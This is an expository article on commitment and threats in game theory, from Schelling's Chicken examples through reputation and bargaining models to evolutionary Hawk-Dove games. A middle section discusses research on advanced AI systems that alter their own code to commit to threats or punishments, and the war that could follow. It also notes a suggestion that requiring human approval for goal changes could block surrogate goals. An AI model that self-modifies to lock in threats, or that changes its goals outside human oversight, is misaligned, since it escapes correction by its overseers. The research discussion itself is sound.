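| Leader produces 6 | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

If the follower sees the leader's output perfectly, the leader produces 6, she produces 3, and he earns 18. Now suppose she relies on a report that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If she is certain he will produce 6, she will treat a report of 4 as an error and still produce 3. But if she produces 3 whatever the report says, he does better by producing 4 and earning 20, so her certainty would be mistaken. The only equilibrium in which neither randomizes is for both to produce 4, as they would if she could not see his output at all.

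Bagwell's argument weakens commitment less in Chicken, where the leader can still win but is no longer guaranteed to. The outcome in which the leader goes straight and the follower swerves was already an equilibrium when neither could see the other's move, so it remains one. The opposite outcome also remains an equilibrium. If the follower is certain that the leader will swerve, she assumes she is mistaken when she sees his steering wheel fly out of the window, and she goes straight. He foresees this, so he keeps the wheel and swerves.

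Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In the example above, suppose the leader produces 6 units 99 percent of the time and 4 units 1 percent of the time. A report of 6 is almost certainly true, so the follower produces 3. A report of 4 is as likely to be true as false, so 3 and 4 are equally good for her. Suppose she then produces 3 about 49 percent of the time. The leader averages about 17.97 from either output, so neither player has a reason to change, and he has lost almost nothing. The equilibrium in which both produce 4 still exists, but van Damme and Hurkens also offered a theory in which players choose the equilibrium that preserves nearly all of the leader's original advantage.

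*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for games with more players. Except with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the error-free game changes very little when there are small errors in observing commitments.

The follower may also have to pay to see the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing can make the leader's commitment worthless. If the follower can predict his move, she will not pay to see it, so he has no reason to choose a move for its effect on her. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they only tend to choose the better move. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that commitment can also keep its value among rational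 players if the follower can choose how much to spend on observing the move more precisely.

Bagwell's follower reasons very well and dismisses what she sees because she is sure of what she has deduced. Real followers may be more inclined to trust what they see. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, a laboratory test of a game like Bagwell's, found no support for his prediction among experienced players.

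### Threats and promises

An unconditional commitment in effect lets a player move first. A threat or promise commits him to a particular response to the other player's move. Schelling used the word "threat" only for a response that the player would rather not carry out when the time came. If a homeowner tells a trespasser that he will call the police, and he would want to call them anyway, he is only giving a warning.

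In Chicken, a threat and a commitment have much the same effect. Suppose one driver moves first, and the second threatens to go straight if she does. If she swerves, he will want to go straight anyway. So he goes straight either way, just as he would if he had no steering wheel.

In other games, a threat may be useless without a promise. In another of Schelling's examples, she moves first and he responds, with his payoff listed first.

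| | She plays left | She plays right |
|---|---|---|
| He answers with top | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| He answers with bottom | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without commitment, she plays left, he answers with top, and he gets 2. If he only threatens to answer left with bottom, which would leave her with 1, she still plays left, because he would answer right with bottom too, leaving her with nothing. If he also promises to answer right with top, she plays right and both get 4. Schelling compared this to offering immunity to spies who come forward, because the threat of a relentless hunt isn't enough to bring them in.

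Promises can be as hard to make credible as threats. A kidnapper may want to release his victim, and the victim may be desperate to promise silence, but they may have no way to make that promise binding. Schelling suggested that the victim might confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each could expose the other. He likewise counted the "right" to be sued as an advantage, because nobody would lend money to a company that could not be sued.

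Schelling argued that a threat can be plausible even if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it more than the other player, which some writers on game theory had denied. Suppose a man threatens to blow out his brains over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. He will get it only if the suit's owner believes he has arranged to have no choice but to do it. If she does, the threat works just as well as a threat to throw scrambled eggs.

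Being unable to comply with a demand can protect a person from threats. In a secret ballot, voters cannot prove how they voted, so nobody gains by threatening them. Schelling pointed out that the secrecy has to be mandatory, because if voters were free to show their ballots, a thug could demand to see them. The law provides this protection, so individual voters don't have to be clever to benefit from it.

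### Threats that leave something to chance

To make a threat to crash credible, a driver has to make himself unable to avoid crashing. Schelling proposed a less drastic threat, in which the driver creates a risk of crashing that he cannot fully control and then does his best to survive. If one person in a rowboat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other won't believe him, but she has more reason to row if he rocks the boat so that it may tip over.

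Suppose that if she goes straight, they crash with probability r, and otherwise he swerves. She averages (1 − r) − 10r, or 1 − 11r, by going straight, and gets −1 by swerving. She should swerve if r is above 2/11, or about 18 percent.

Now suppose she may ignore the threat. He gets 1 if she yields. If she does not, he averages −10r − (1 − r), or −1 − 9r. If he swerved without making a threat, he would get −1. The threat is therefore worth making if the probability that she yields is above 9r/(2 + 9r).

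| Chance of a crash if she goes straight | Does she have reason to yield? | How likely she must be to yield for the threat to beat swerving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | |
| 2 in 11, about 18% | She is indifferent | 45% |
| 50% | Yes | 69% |
| 100% | Yes | 82% |

A risk just above 18 percent is enough to make a rational opponent yield, and a larger one only makes a failed threat worse for the player who made it. This assumes that opponents either respond to these payoffs or can't be moved at all. If some fear the crash less than others, a larger risk will persuade more of them. Schelling made this point about burglars, some of whom steal for fun.

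The threat can also cause a crash when the other driver is willing to comply, because she may not have time to yield. In another of Schelling's examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun, and the driver speeds up to make him throw it out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker understands what is happening. In Chicken, suppose the chance of crashing before the other driver can yield is one-fifth of the chance if she refuses. If refusing carries a 2 in 11 risk of a crash, the threat has an average payoff of 0.6, including these accidents. If refusing makes a crash certain, the average is −1.2, which is worse than swerving, even though she always tries to comply.

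To use this tactic well, a player has to be able to choose the size of the risk but unable to remove it afterwards. A driver who can always save the car at the last moment will struggle to frighten anyone who knows he can. A clumsy driver can easily frighten others, but he may not know whether he is creating an 18 percent risk or an 80 percent one.

### The chain-store paradox and reputation

Often a player has no way to bind himself in advance or to create a risk that both sides share. Reinhard Selten (1978), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, asked whether such a player could make a threat credible by carrying it out a few times. The owner of a chain has stores in 20 towns. In one town after another, a rival decides whether to open a competing store. If the rival stays out, the owner earns 5 and the rival earns 1. If she enters and he shares the market, they earn 2 each. If she enters and he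 starts a price war, both earn nothing.

The owner seems to do best by fighting the first few rivals to discourage the rest. Even if he had to fight 11 of them, he would earn 45 as long as the other 9 stayed out, more than the 40 he would get by sharing every market. But in the last town he has no one left to discourage, so he will share the market. The rival in the 19th town can work out that fighting her would not affect what happens in the 20th, so he will share with her too. The same argument applies to the 18th town and so on back to the first, so all 20 rivals enter. Selten found no fault in the logic, but he said that in the owner's place he would fight anyway and would be surprised if it did not work.

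Kreps and Wilson, in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts, in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, offered a solution in 1982. The argument that works backward from the last town requires every rival to be certain that the owner is rational in the ordinary way. If rivals instead see a 1 percent chance that he is the kind of owner who always fights, an ordinary owner can gain by pretending to be that kind.

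With Selten's payoffs, a rival stays out if she thinks the chance of a price war is above one-half. In the last town only a belligerent owner would fight, so she stays out only if she thinks he is probably belligerent. One town earlier, a suspicion of 1 in 4 is enough. If an ordinary owner would fight there one time in three, the total chance of a fight is 1/4 plus a third of 3/4, which is one-half, and an owner who has just fought is equally likely to be belligerent or ordinary. Each additional town halves the suspicion needed. With seven towns left, it is 1 in 128, which is less than 1 percent, so the first 14 rivals stay out without a fight. By Kreps and Wilson's method, an ordinary owner averages 82 in total, about twice what he would get if the rivals were certain he was ordinary.

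He needs some ability to do this, because he has to see the value of the imitation and keep it up at a loss. But it would not help him if his rivals could read his mind, because his advantage depends on their thinking that he may be less reasonable than he is.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a player who meets a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows his record. If the opponents initially think there is some chance, however small, that he always makes a certain move, and he is patient enough, he can get almost as much as if he could commit to that move.

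In Chicken, an opponent goes straight only if she thinks the chance that he will do the same is 1 in 10 or less. If he does go straight, the next opponent must consider it at least ten times more likely than before that he never swerves. If opponents initially put that chance at 1 in 500, it rises to at least 1 in 50 after one crash and 1 in 5 after two, and from then on everyone swerves. He therefore crashes at most twice. After two crashes, he needs more than 18 wins to have done better than in the random equilibrium, and with real cars he probably wouldn't survive to play those games. A reputation for carrying out threats is most useful when a player can withstand the damage from carrying out a few, but in the worst cases of Chicken a single crash is ruinous.

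### Delegation and deliberate irrationality

A player can also let someone else carry out the threat. In one of Schelling's examples, a player who responds to the other's move himself gets 1, because the other can count on him to choose his best response. If he irrevocably hands the decision to an agent with different interests, the other player behaves differently, and the player who delegated gets 5, or 3 after paying the agent. Insurance companies can threaten to sue more convincingly than their customers, because they have a reputation to protect in later cases. Schelling also mentions using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money.

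Hiring a sadist to carry out a threat can be rational, and the employer keeps his own judgment for everything else. But this works only if he can't call the sadist off. If he can, the victim will appeal to him, and the threat will be no more credible than if he had to carry it out himself.

A player can also gain by changing himself. Schelling thought of rationality more as a collection of things a person could disable, such as a hearing aid, a mail service, or the hand he signs checks with, than as a part of the soul. He had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate, deliberately or by instinct, a carelessness about injury that makes them hard to discipline.

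The philosopher Derek Parfit took the idea further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. In his example, a robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are on their way but will arrive too late. The man thinks the robber may kill the family even if he gets the gold, so that they cannot identify him. The man therefore takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He tells the robber to go ahead and kill his children because he loves them. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can do nothing useful except run away.

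The drug has to meet most of the conditions for any other commitment. The robber has to notice the change, and a father who takes the drug in private and shows no sign of it might still lose his children. The father also has to be rational enough to take it before the shooting starts. If he had always been mad, the robber's threats would not have worked on him either, but he would have stayed mad for the rest of his life.

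The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that ordinary emotions also serve as commitments, without any planning. In his example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase, and Jones would lose $300 in earnings by spending a day in court to get it back. Smith can steal it safely if he knows that Jones cares only about money. But if he knows that Jones would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves it alone, and Jones keeps both his briefcase and his earnings.

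The anger has to be visible and hard to fake. Frank pointed to blushing, the voice, and facial muscles that most people cannot move at will. Schelling had similarly thought that revenge was a more convincing motive in people who really were vengeful. Someone who could imitate anger perfectly would get the benefit of a temper without the drawbacks, but if everyone could do it, Smith would stop paying attention to angry faces.

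How much a temper helps its owner depends on how much he loses when it deters no one. If every thief ignores Jones's anger, he loses $300 per theft instead of $200, so he is better off with the anger if it deters more than a third of the thieves who would otherwise have robbed him. For a driver whose pride will never let him swerve, the threshold is 82 percent of the drivers who would otherwise have gone straight.

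## What happens when both players can commit

If both drivers can throw out their steering wheels, each has to choose without knowing what the other will do, and that choice can itself be a game of Chicken.

### Chicken one step earlier

Suppose each driver's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q. If it fails, the driver can still swerve. Both drivers try at the same moment and then see the results. If only one driver is committed, the other swerves. If neither is committed, both swerve.

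If both players try to commit, both succeed with probability q², in which case they crash. Each is equally likely to be the only one who succeeds, so each player's wins and losses cancel out and his average payoff is −10q². If only one player tries, he averages q and the other averages −q.

| | Second driver attempts | Second driver abstains |
|---|---|---|
| First driver attempts | −10q², −10q² | q, −q |
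| First driver abstains | −q, q | 0, 0 |

Attempting is always better against a driver who abstains. Against one who attempts, it is better only if q is below 1/10.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average if both attempt | Average for abstaining against an attempter |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.025 | −0.05 |
| 10% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 50% | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| 100% | −10 | −1 |

When q is below 1/10, attempting is therefore better whatever the other driver does, so both attempt, and both do worse than if neither had, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When q is above 1/10, each driver's best response is to do the opposite of the other, so the choice is another game of Chicken. When q is 1, the payoffs are exactly those of the original game.

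This new game of Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random whether to try to commit. Each tries with probability 1/(10q), where q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so each ends up committed one time in ten. They crash once in 100 plays and average −0.1, just as in the random equilibrium of the original game. Drivers whose attempts always succeed make fewer attempts than drivers whose attempts succeed one time in five, but they do no better.

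One driver may be better at committing than the other. Suppose her attempts succeed half the time and his succeed 5 percent of the time. A failed attempt has no effect. A successful one lowers her payoff by 9 points if he is also committed and raises it by 1 point if he isn't, so she should try to commit if the chance that he is committed is below 10 percent. That chance is at most 5 percent, so she should try whether or not he does. The same threshold applies to him, and because her attempts succeed half the time, he should not try. She then averages 0.5 points and he averages −0.5.

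Her advantage disappears if his chance of success rises to 20 percent. There are then two equilibria in which only one driver attempts to commit, and her greater skill does not determine which driver that is. In the equilibrium where both randomize over whether to attempt, each has an average payoff of −0.1.

### Bargaining when commitments can fail

If a player loses c points in a crash, the threshold for attempting a commitment is 1/c instead of 1/10. The closer the loss from crashing is to the loss from yielding, the more reliable a commitment can be while still tempting both players to attempt it. In bargaining, the two losses may be the same. For example, a person who faces a demand for the whole pie gets nothing whether they yield or the talks fail.

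In 2008, the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied bargaining in which both sides can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2010) explains the reasoning in that study. If commitments never fail, a bargainer who expects the other to commit does better to stay flexible and accept what is left. If commitments sometimes fail, an opponent's aggressive demand leaves her so little to lose that she commits too, in the hope that only her commitment will hold.

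For example, suppose two people are dividing $100. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time. They split the money evenly if neither is committed and get nothing if both are. If one person tries to commit, the other averages $5 by not trying, because the first person's attempt fails one time in ten and they each get $50. The other would average $9.50 by trying too. So both try, and 81 percent of the time they get nothing, although they could have had $50 each if neither had tried.

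In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), Crawford had earlier let the players decide for themselves whether to back down. Dutta, in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), calls this the first formal analysis of Schelling's ideas about commitment in bargaining. Each player announces a demand and then privately learns the cost of retreating from it, which is either zero or more than the whole pie. Each may demand too much, hoping to face the high cost while the other player faces none and gives in.

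In Dutta's version of this model, each player has a probability q of facing a large loss from retreating. There is always an equilibrium in which the probability of disagreement is q². If q is below one-half, every equilibrium has some risk of disagreement. As in the Chicken calculation, unreliable commitments make conflict harder to avoid, even though each attempt to commit is less likely to end in conflict.

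Dutta then allowed intermediate costs of retreating and let both players learn the costs, almost exactly, before deciding whether to retreat. A greedy demand now gives the opponent less reason to concede. If high costs are common enough, both players can demand half in equilibrium, and disagreement can't occur. Dutta's example is the dispute between the activist Anna Hazare and the Indian government over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither side knew how the public would react. The public then supported Hazare, which raised his cost of retreating and lowered the government's, and the government backed down.

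How long commitments last also matters. Miettinen and Perea found that if commitments expire after each round of offers, the players agree immediately. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), in *Tough negotiations*, considered commitments that wear off at random. The players start with incompatible demands and agree once one player's commitment wears off, so the conflict delays agreement instead of preventing it. This can apply to a union and an employer, who have time to wait, but not to two drivers approaching each other at high speed.

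People may do better than these models predict if they share an idea of what is fair. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide €12. One person proposed a division, and both could first commit to a minimum share. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the other person got nothing. Under the theory Chlaß and Miettinen prefer, the proposer should not commit and the other person should demand €10. In the experiment, both mostly committed to about half, and in the later rounds almost no money went to waste.

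### Commitment races

An even split of €12 is easy to think of, and both people can see that it is. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worried about players who commit before finding any such common standard. He had in mind advanced AI systems that can change their own code, though he described his claims as "weakly held".

Kokotajlo's argument is about "consequentialists", which he defines as agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. They don't care how a situation came about, such as whether their options are bad because someone set out to extort them. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they will give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

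When both players can commit, the one who commits first can largely control the other. A player commits second if she already knows about the other's commitment when she makes her own, even if hers comes earlier in time. She may have seen him make his, or worked out that he would, like the agent who simulates her predictor.

This makes it risky to think for too long. With more thought, she could choose a wiser commitment, but she might also discover what the other agent has committed to, and then she would give in. She therefore has a reason to commit sooner, with less thought than she would otherwise give it. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a pot of money or let it grow. Both gain if they wait, but each wants to take the money just before the other does.

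In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two players' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

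The two standards can lead to very different divisions. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 acres. One can use all of them, the other can use only 50, and neither gets anything if they fight. The Nash solution gives them 50 acres each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each system two-thirds of what it can use, or about 67 and 33 acres. If each has committed to the standard that favors it, together they demand about 117 acres. Even if both applied their standards correctly, their commitments now prevent them from using their intelligence to find a compromise.

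Kokotajlo considered the objection that such clever systems would foresee this. He replied that they might be less wise when they commit than they will be later, since the race pushes them to commit early. Another objection was that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that an AI system could bind itself much more easily, by changing its code. He gave the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asked how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit herself to it.

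Parfit described a crash of this kind in *Reasons and Persons*. Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The other escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats. Parfit considers both changes rational. But the bomb's owner forgets that the other man has changed, and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other man refuses, the owner carries out his threat, and both die.

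A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested blindfolds. If both drivers wear them, neither has a reason to throw out their steering wheel, because the other won't see it. The reader added that a driver could also carry a scanner that beeps if the other car swerves. Kokotajlo answered that the best combination of equipment depends on what the other driver brings, so two drivers who guess wrong can still crash.

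### Refusing some of the time

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the comments that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky considers $5 each fair. If someone demanded $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand would then earn slightly less than $5 on average, which is less than an even split would earn, however early the other player committed to it.

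His policy costs him some money if the other player makes the demand anyway. Accepting five times in six gives him about $3.33 on average, compared with $4 if he always accepted and nothing if he always refused.

The same policy works in Chicken. Suppose a driver treats both swerving as the fair outcome and goes straight with probability r against an opponent committed to going straight. The opponent then averages 1 − 11r, as he does against a threat that leaves something to chance. When r is 1/11, he averages 0, the same as when both swerve, so he gains nothing by committing. The driver averages −1 − 9/11, or about −1.82, instead of the −1 she would get by always swerving.

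Whether she gains by refusing to swerve depends on how many opponents her policy deters from committing. Suppose that all of them would commit if she always swerved, and that both drivers swerve when her policy deters an opponent. Refusing one time in 11 is then better for her than always swerving if it deters more than 45 percent of opponents. Always refusing would have to deter more than 90 percent, because she loses 10 points each time it fails.

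Kokotajlo replied that Yudkowsky's policy is not consequentialist by his definition, since an agent following it sometimes chooses a crash it could have avoided. He agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he was less sure that people would build AI systems like that. Under standard accounts of rationality, a player should make the best response. This works well enough in many situations that a system might learn it early and get caught in a race to commit before it learned anything better. But he thought bullying would stop working once enough agents refused to give in to it.

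A more basic problem is that the policy can only deter an opponent who takes it into account before he commits. He may have expected her to follow some other policy, or he may have committed early to avoid being influenced by hers. Refusing then leaves her worse off without having deterred him.

The policy also requires an idea of fairness, which the opponent may not share. In the 100-acre example, suppose the first system demands 67 acres and the second thinks the first deserves only 50. The second would accept about three times in four, so they would fight one time in four. If instead the second demands 50 and the first thinks the second deserves only 33, they would fight one time in three. This is much better than certain war, but the two systems still fight often even though each is trying to be fair.

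Another commenter, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that it has a good solution even in theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, not deriving one from first principles.

### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, disputes the claim that agents have to hurry. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment until it has made its own. Neither side can then gain by committing early, because the other won't see the commitment in time to give in to it.

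Two agents that both refuse to look may still make incompatible demands. The post therefore proposes penalties that grow with the size of the conflict. Suppose each side commits to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 percent each. Under the same rule, they would get 20 percent each if both demanded 60 percent, and nothing if both demanded two-thirds. Small disagreements destroy little of the pie, but the rule still relies on the agents having similar ideas of a reasonable share.

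Four days after publishing the post, its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent might add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. The exception seems harmless, since it can't encourage ultimatums from people who don't know about it. But if agents reason this way, an opponent who commits before thinking about them wins again. The author still thought the graded penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

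### Updateless policies

A related idea is for an agent to be "updateless", which means following the policy it would have chosen before learning anything, rather than choosing the best move given what it now knows. If an updateless driver sees the other driver throw out his steering wheel, she considers how she would have wanted to respond to such drivers in general, including those who would have kept their wheels if they had expected her to go straight. She can therefore predict the other driver's move without being forced to swerve.

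But the policy depends on what she believed at the start. Suppose two updateless drivers each began by believing that 95 percent of opponents would foresee a policy of always going straight and give way. The policy beats always swerving if more than 82 percent give way, so both adopt it. When they meet, each can see that the other isn't going to yield. An ordinary driver would then swerve and lose 1 point. But these two had already counted such meetings among the other 5 percent when they chose the policy, so they keep going straight and crash.

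More evidence wouldn't help updateless players, since they chose not to let evidence change their policies. Thinking longer before they fix those policies might help, but they still have to decide when to stop. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which makes it a way of racing to commit first as well as a possible way out of the race. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had no way to bind himself.

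### Shared signals and programs that read each other

The simplest solution that requires more than the players binding themselves is a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Suppose a light shows one driver green and the other red, with each driver equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red knows the other will go straight, so her best response is to swerve. This gives the driver who sees green a reason to go straight. They never crash, and each averages 0 instead of the −0.1 of the random equilibrium. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

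The drivers need to notice the light and expect each other to follow it, but they don't have to commit to obeying it. If they choose the light themselves, each would prefer one that is green for her more often, and they could race to commit to different lights. A light also can't help once both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels.

Players can make their commitments depend on each other by submitting programs that read each other's code before choosing a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed this setup in 2004. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

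In Chicken, the program needs a milder punishment. Suppose it swerves if the other program is a copy of itself and otherwise goes straight with probability 1/11. If both players use it, both swerve. A player who instead submits a program that always goes straight averages 0, so he gains nothing by switching.

The size of the punishment matters most when the players mean well but write different programs. If two people write versions of this program that don't recognize each other, each program goes straight one time in 11, and each player averages about −0.08. If the programs always went straight against anything unfamiliar, they would crash every time and each player would get −10. Even a misplaced comma could keep the programs from recognizing each other, because they would no longer be exact copies.

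Players can't work out which program to write just by reading each other's code. Each could submit a program that demands the better outcome for its author. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an online post from 2026, therefore lets the players bind themselves in stages, and doesn't assume that they write their programs at the same moment or reach an equilibrium. For example, an AI system could promise early on to bargain impartially but choose a definite program only after it has thought more or learned more about the other player.

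A player who delays committing is open to pressure in the meantime. Suppose Alice is preparing a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it, and Bob considers committing to a very high demand. He has a reason to do this only if he expects it to influence her. She could therefore refuse to learn about his commitments until her program is ready, and show him that she is doing so. But Bob may be doing the same, in which case neither learns of the other's demands until both have committed.

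### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can't agree on what is fair might still agree to make their conflicts less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how they bargain that leaves no player worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

Making conflict less harmful does not by itself make the players better off. Suppose that foam bumpers reduce each driver's loss from a crash in Chicken from 10 points to 2. In the new random equilibrium, each driver goes straight half the time and averages −0.5, which is worse than the −0.1 they averaged without bumpers. But if both bind themselves to drive as they would have without bumpers, each goes straight only one time in ten and averages −0.02. If they would have crashed for certain without bumpers, they still crash under this commitment, but each loses 2 points instead of 10.

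The promise has to be binding. Now that bumpers make crashes mild, a driver who knows that the other will go straight only one time in ten can average a payoff of 0.7 by always going straight herself. Each driver must therefore be able to check that the other isn't going straight more often than promised.

"Surrogate goals" apply the same idea to threats. Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down a shop. The owner hands all negotiations to an agent who will pay as much to protect a cheap wooden sign as to protect the shop. The extortionist can now demand just as much by threatening the sign, which is easier and less risky to burn. If the agent refuses and the extortionist burns the sign, the owner loses only the sign. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias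 Baumann named it a year later.

Finding such improvements can be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives efficient methods for determining whether one exists in some cases and proves that other cases are NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every such case quickly. Players who are better at computing may therefore find agreements that others miss, and both sides would benefit.

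The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that tries to prevent conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. DiGiovanni argues that these changes can reduce the harm from conflict without shifting bargaining power. In the example with 100 acres, both systems could keep their demands and their standards of fairness, and agree only that a failed negotiation should lead to something less destructive than war.

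But a player who expects conflict to do little damage may demand more from the start, as a driver might take more risks if she knew the cars would have bumpers. The other player would then have reason to refuse the arrangement. The agenda treats this as an open problem and looks for conditions under which joining the arrangement does not encourage higher demands.

One reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work all this out for themselves. DiGiovanni expects they probably would, but worries that they or their developers could rule out these agreements first. For example, a developer might take the seemingly prudent step of forbidding an AI system to change its goals without human approval. The system then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if no human were available to approve it.

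The work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports a first set of tests of whether current AI models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. It also reports that the organization had very few people to work on the agenda.

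## Simulated populations and tournaments of simple and clever strategies

Players in evolutionary models inherit their strategies, whereas the players discussed so far chose their own strategies and commitments. A strategy spreads if the players who have it do better than average. The modeler decides how much each player can reason, if at all. Such models can show that an outcome doesn't require intelligence, or that intelligence helps under certain conditions, but not how often real conflicts meet those conditions.

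### Hawks and Doves

The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals that compete for food or mates often avoid serious fights, as when a stag yields to a rival. Their 1973 paper *The logic of animal conflict* led to the Hawk-Dove game, in which the players don't reason. Hawks always fight, while Doves back down from Hawks and share with other Doves.

In *Evolutionary Game Theory*, Carr (2025) gives the standard payoffs. The animals compete for something worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that costs C. When two Hawks fight, each wins half the time, so each averages (V − C)/2. With V = 2 and C = 10, the payoffs are as follows.

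| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −4 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

Subtracting 1 from every payoff gives the game of Chicken used earlier, except that a crash costs 5 points instead of 10.

Let h be the share of Hawks in the population.

- A Hawk averages −4h + 2(1 − h), or 2 − 6h.
- A Dove averages 1 − h.

The averages are equal when h = 1/5. Hawks do better than Doves and spread when they are rarer than that, and do worse and decline when they are more common, so the population settles at 20 percent Hawks. For other values of V and C, a Hawk's average exceeds a Dove's by (V − hC)/2, so the stable share of Hawks is V/C. If the prize outweighs the injury (V > C), everyone ends up a Hawk.

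The 20 percent is also the probability of going straight in the random equilibrium of this version of Chicken. Evolution leads to it without any animal calculating or choosing at random. The animals average 0.8 per contest, compared with 1 in a population of only Doves. But a population of only Doves wouldn't last, because the first Hawk would get 2 from every contest.

Animals can do better by following a convention. Suppose each animal is equally likely to be the owner of a territory or an intruder, and animals fight when they are owners and back down when they are intruders. The owner then always keeps the territory, nobody gets hurt, and each animal averages 1. Neither a Hawk nor a Dove could spread in this population, because both would average less than 1. A Hawk would get 2 as an owner but −4 as an intruder, averaging −1. A Dove would get 1 as an owner, because the intruder wouldn't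 fight either, and nothing as an intruder, averaging 0.5.

Ownership works here like the traffic light described earlier. The animals don't have to predict or calculate anything, but they must agree on who the owner is. If both think they are the owner in more than 4 percent of contests, their average payoff is less than 0.8 and they would do better as a mixture of Hawks and Doves. The opposite convention, in which the intruder fights and the owner leaves, is just as stable with these payoffs. The model therefore explains why a convention lasts, but not why animals have one instead of the other.

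Morikawa, Hanley and Orbell considered what abilities such contests require in *Cognitive requirements for hawk-dove games* (2002). In the simple model above, a Hawk doesn't need to know anything about its opponent, and a Dove only has to notice that it is under attack. An animal that plays a best response has to predict whether its opponent will fight.

### Whether deeper reasoning spreads

In other models, the ability to reason evolves. Stahl's *Evolution of Smartn Players* (1991; final version published 1993) used a hierarchy of "smartness". The simplest players inherit a fixed move. Players at each higher level assume that everyone else is less smart, work out what the others might do, and choose a sensible response. Less smart players who were lucky tended to do better than smarter ones. A player born with the right move doesn't need to work it out, so she does better than a smarter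 player if thinking reduces a player's payoff at all. This result depends on everyone playing the same game repeatedly, since a move that is right in one game may be wrong in another.

In *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, a working version of a 2012 article, Mohlin (2009) considered players who face unfamiliar games. Level-0 players choose at random. Level-1 players respond best to level 0, level-2 players respond best to the mixture of levels 0 and 1 in the population, and so on. Everyone above level 0 therefore assumes that nobody else thinks as deeply as they do. In experiments, most people seem to be at level 1 or 2, and Mohlin asked why evolution had not made them deeper thinkers.

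In the Hawk-Dove game above, level-0 players act as Hawks half the time, so level-1 players do best as Doves. If level-0 players are rare, level-2 players expect to meet Doves and act as Hawks. They do better than the level-1 players until they make up about 20 percent of the population, after which they fight each other too often. They predict the level-1 players correctly but don't realize that there are others like themselves. Mohlin proved that in games of this kind no population with only one level is stable. Any population that starts with all levels ends up with the stable share of Hawks.

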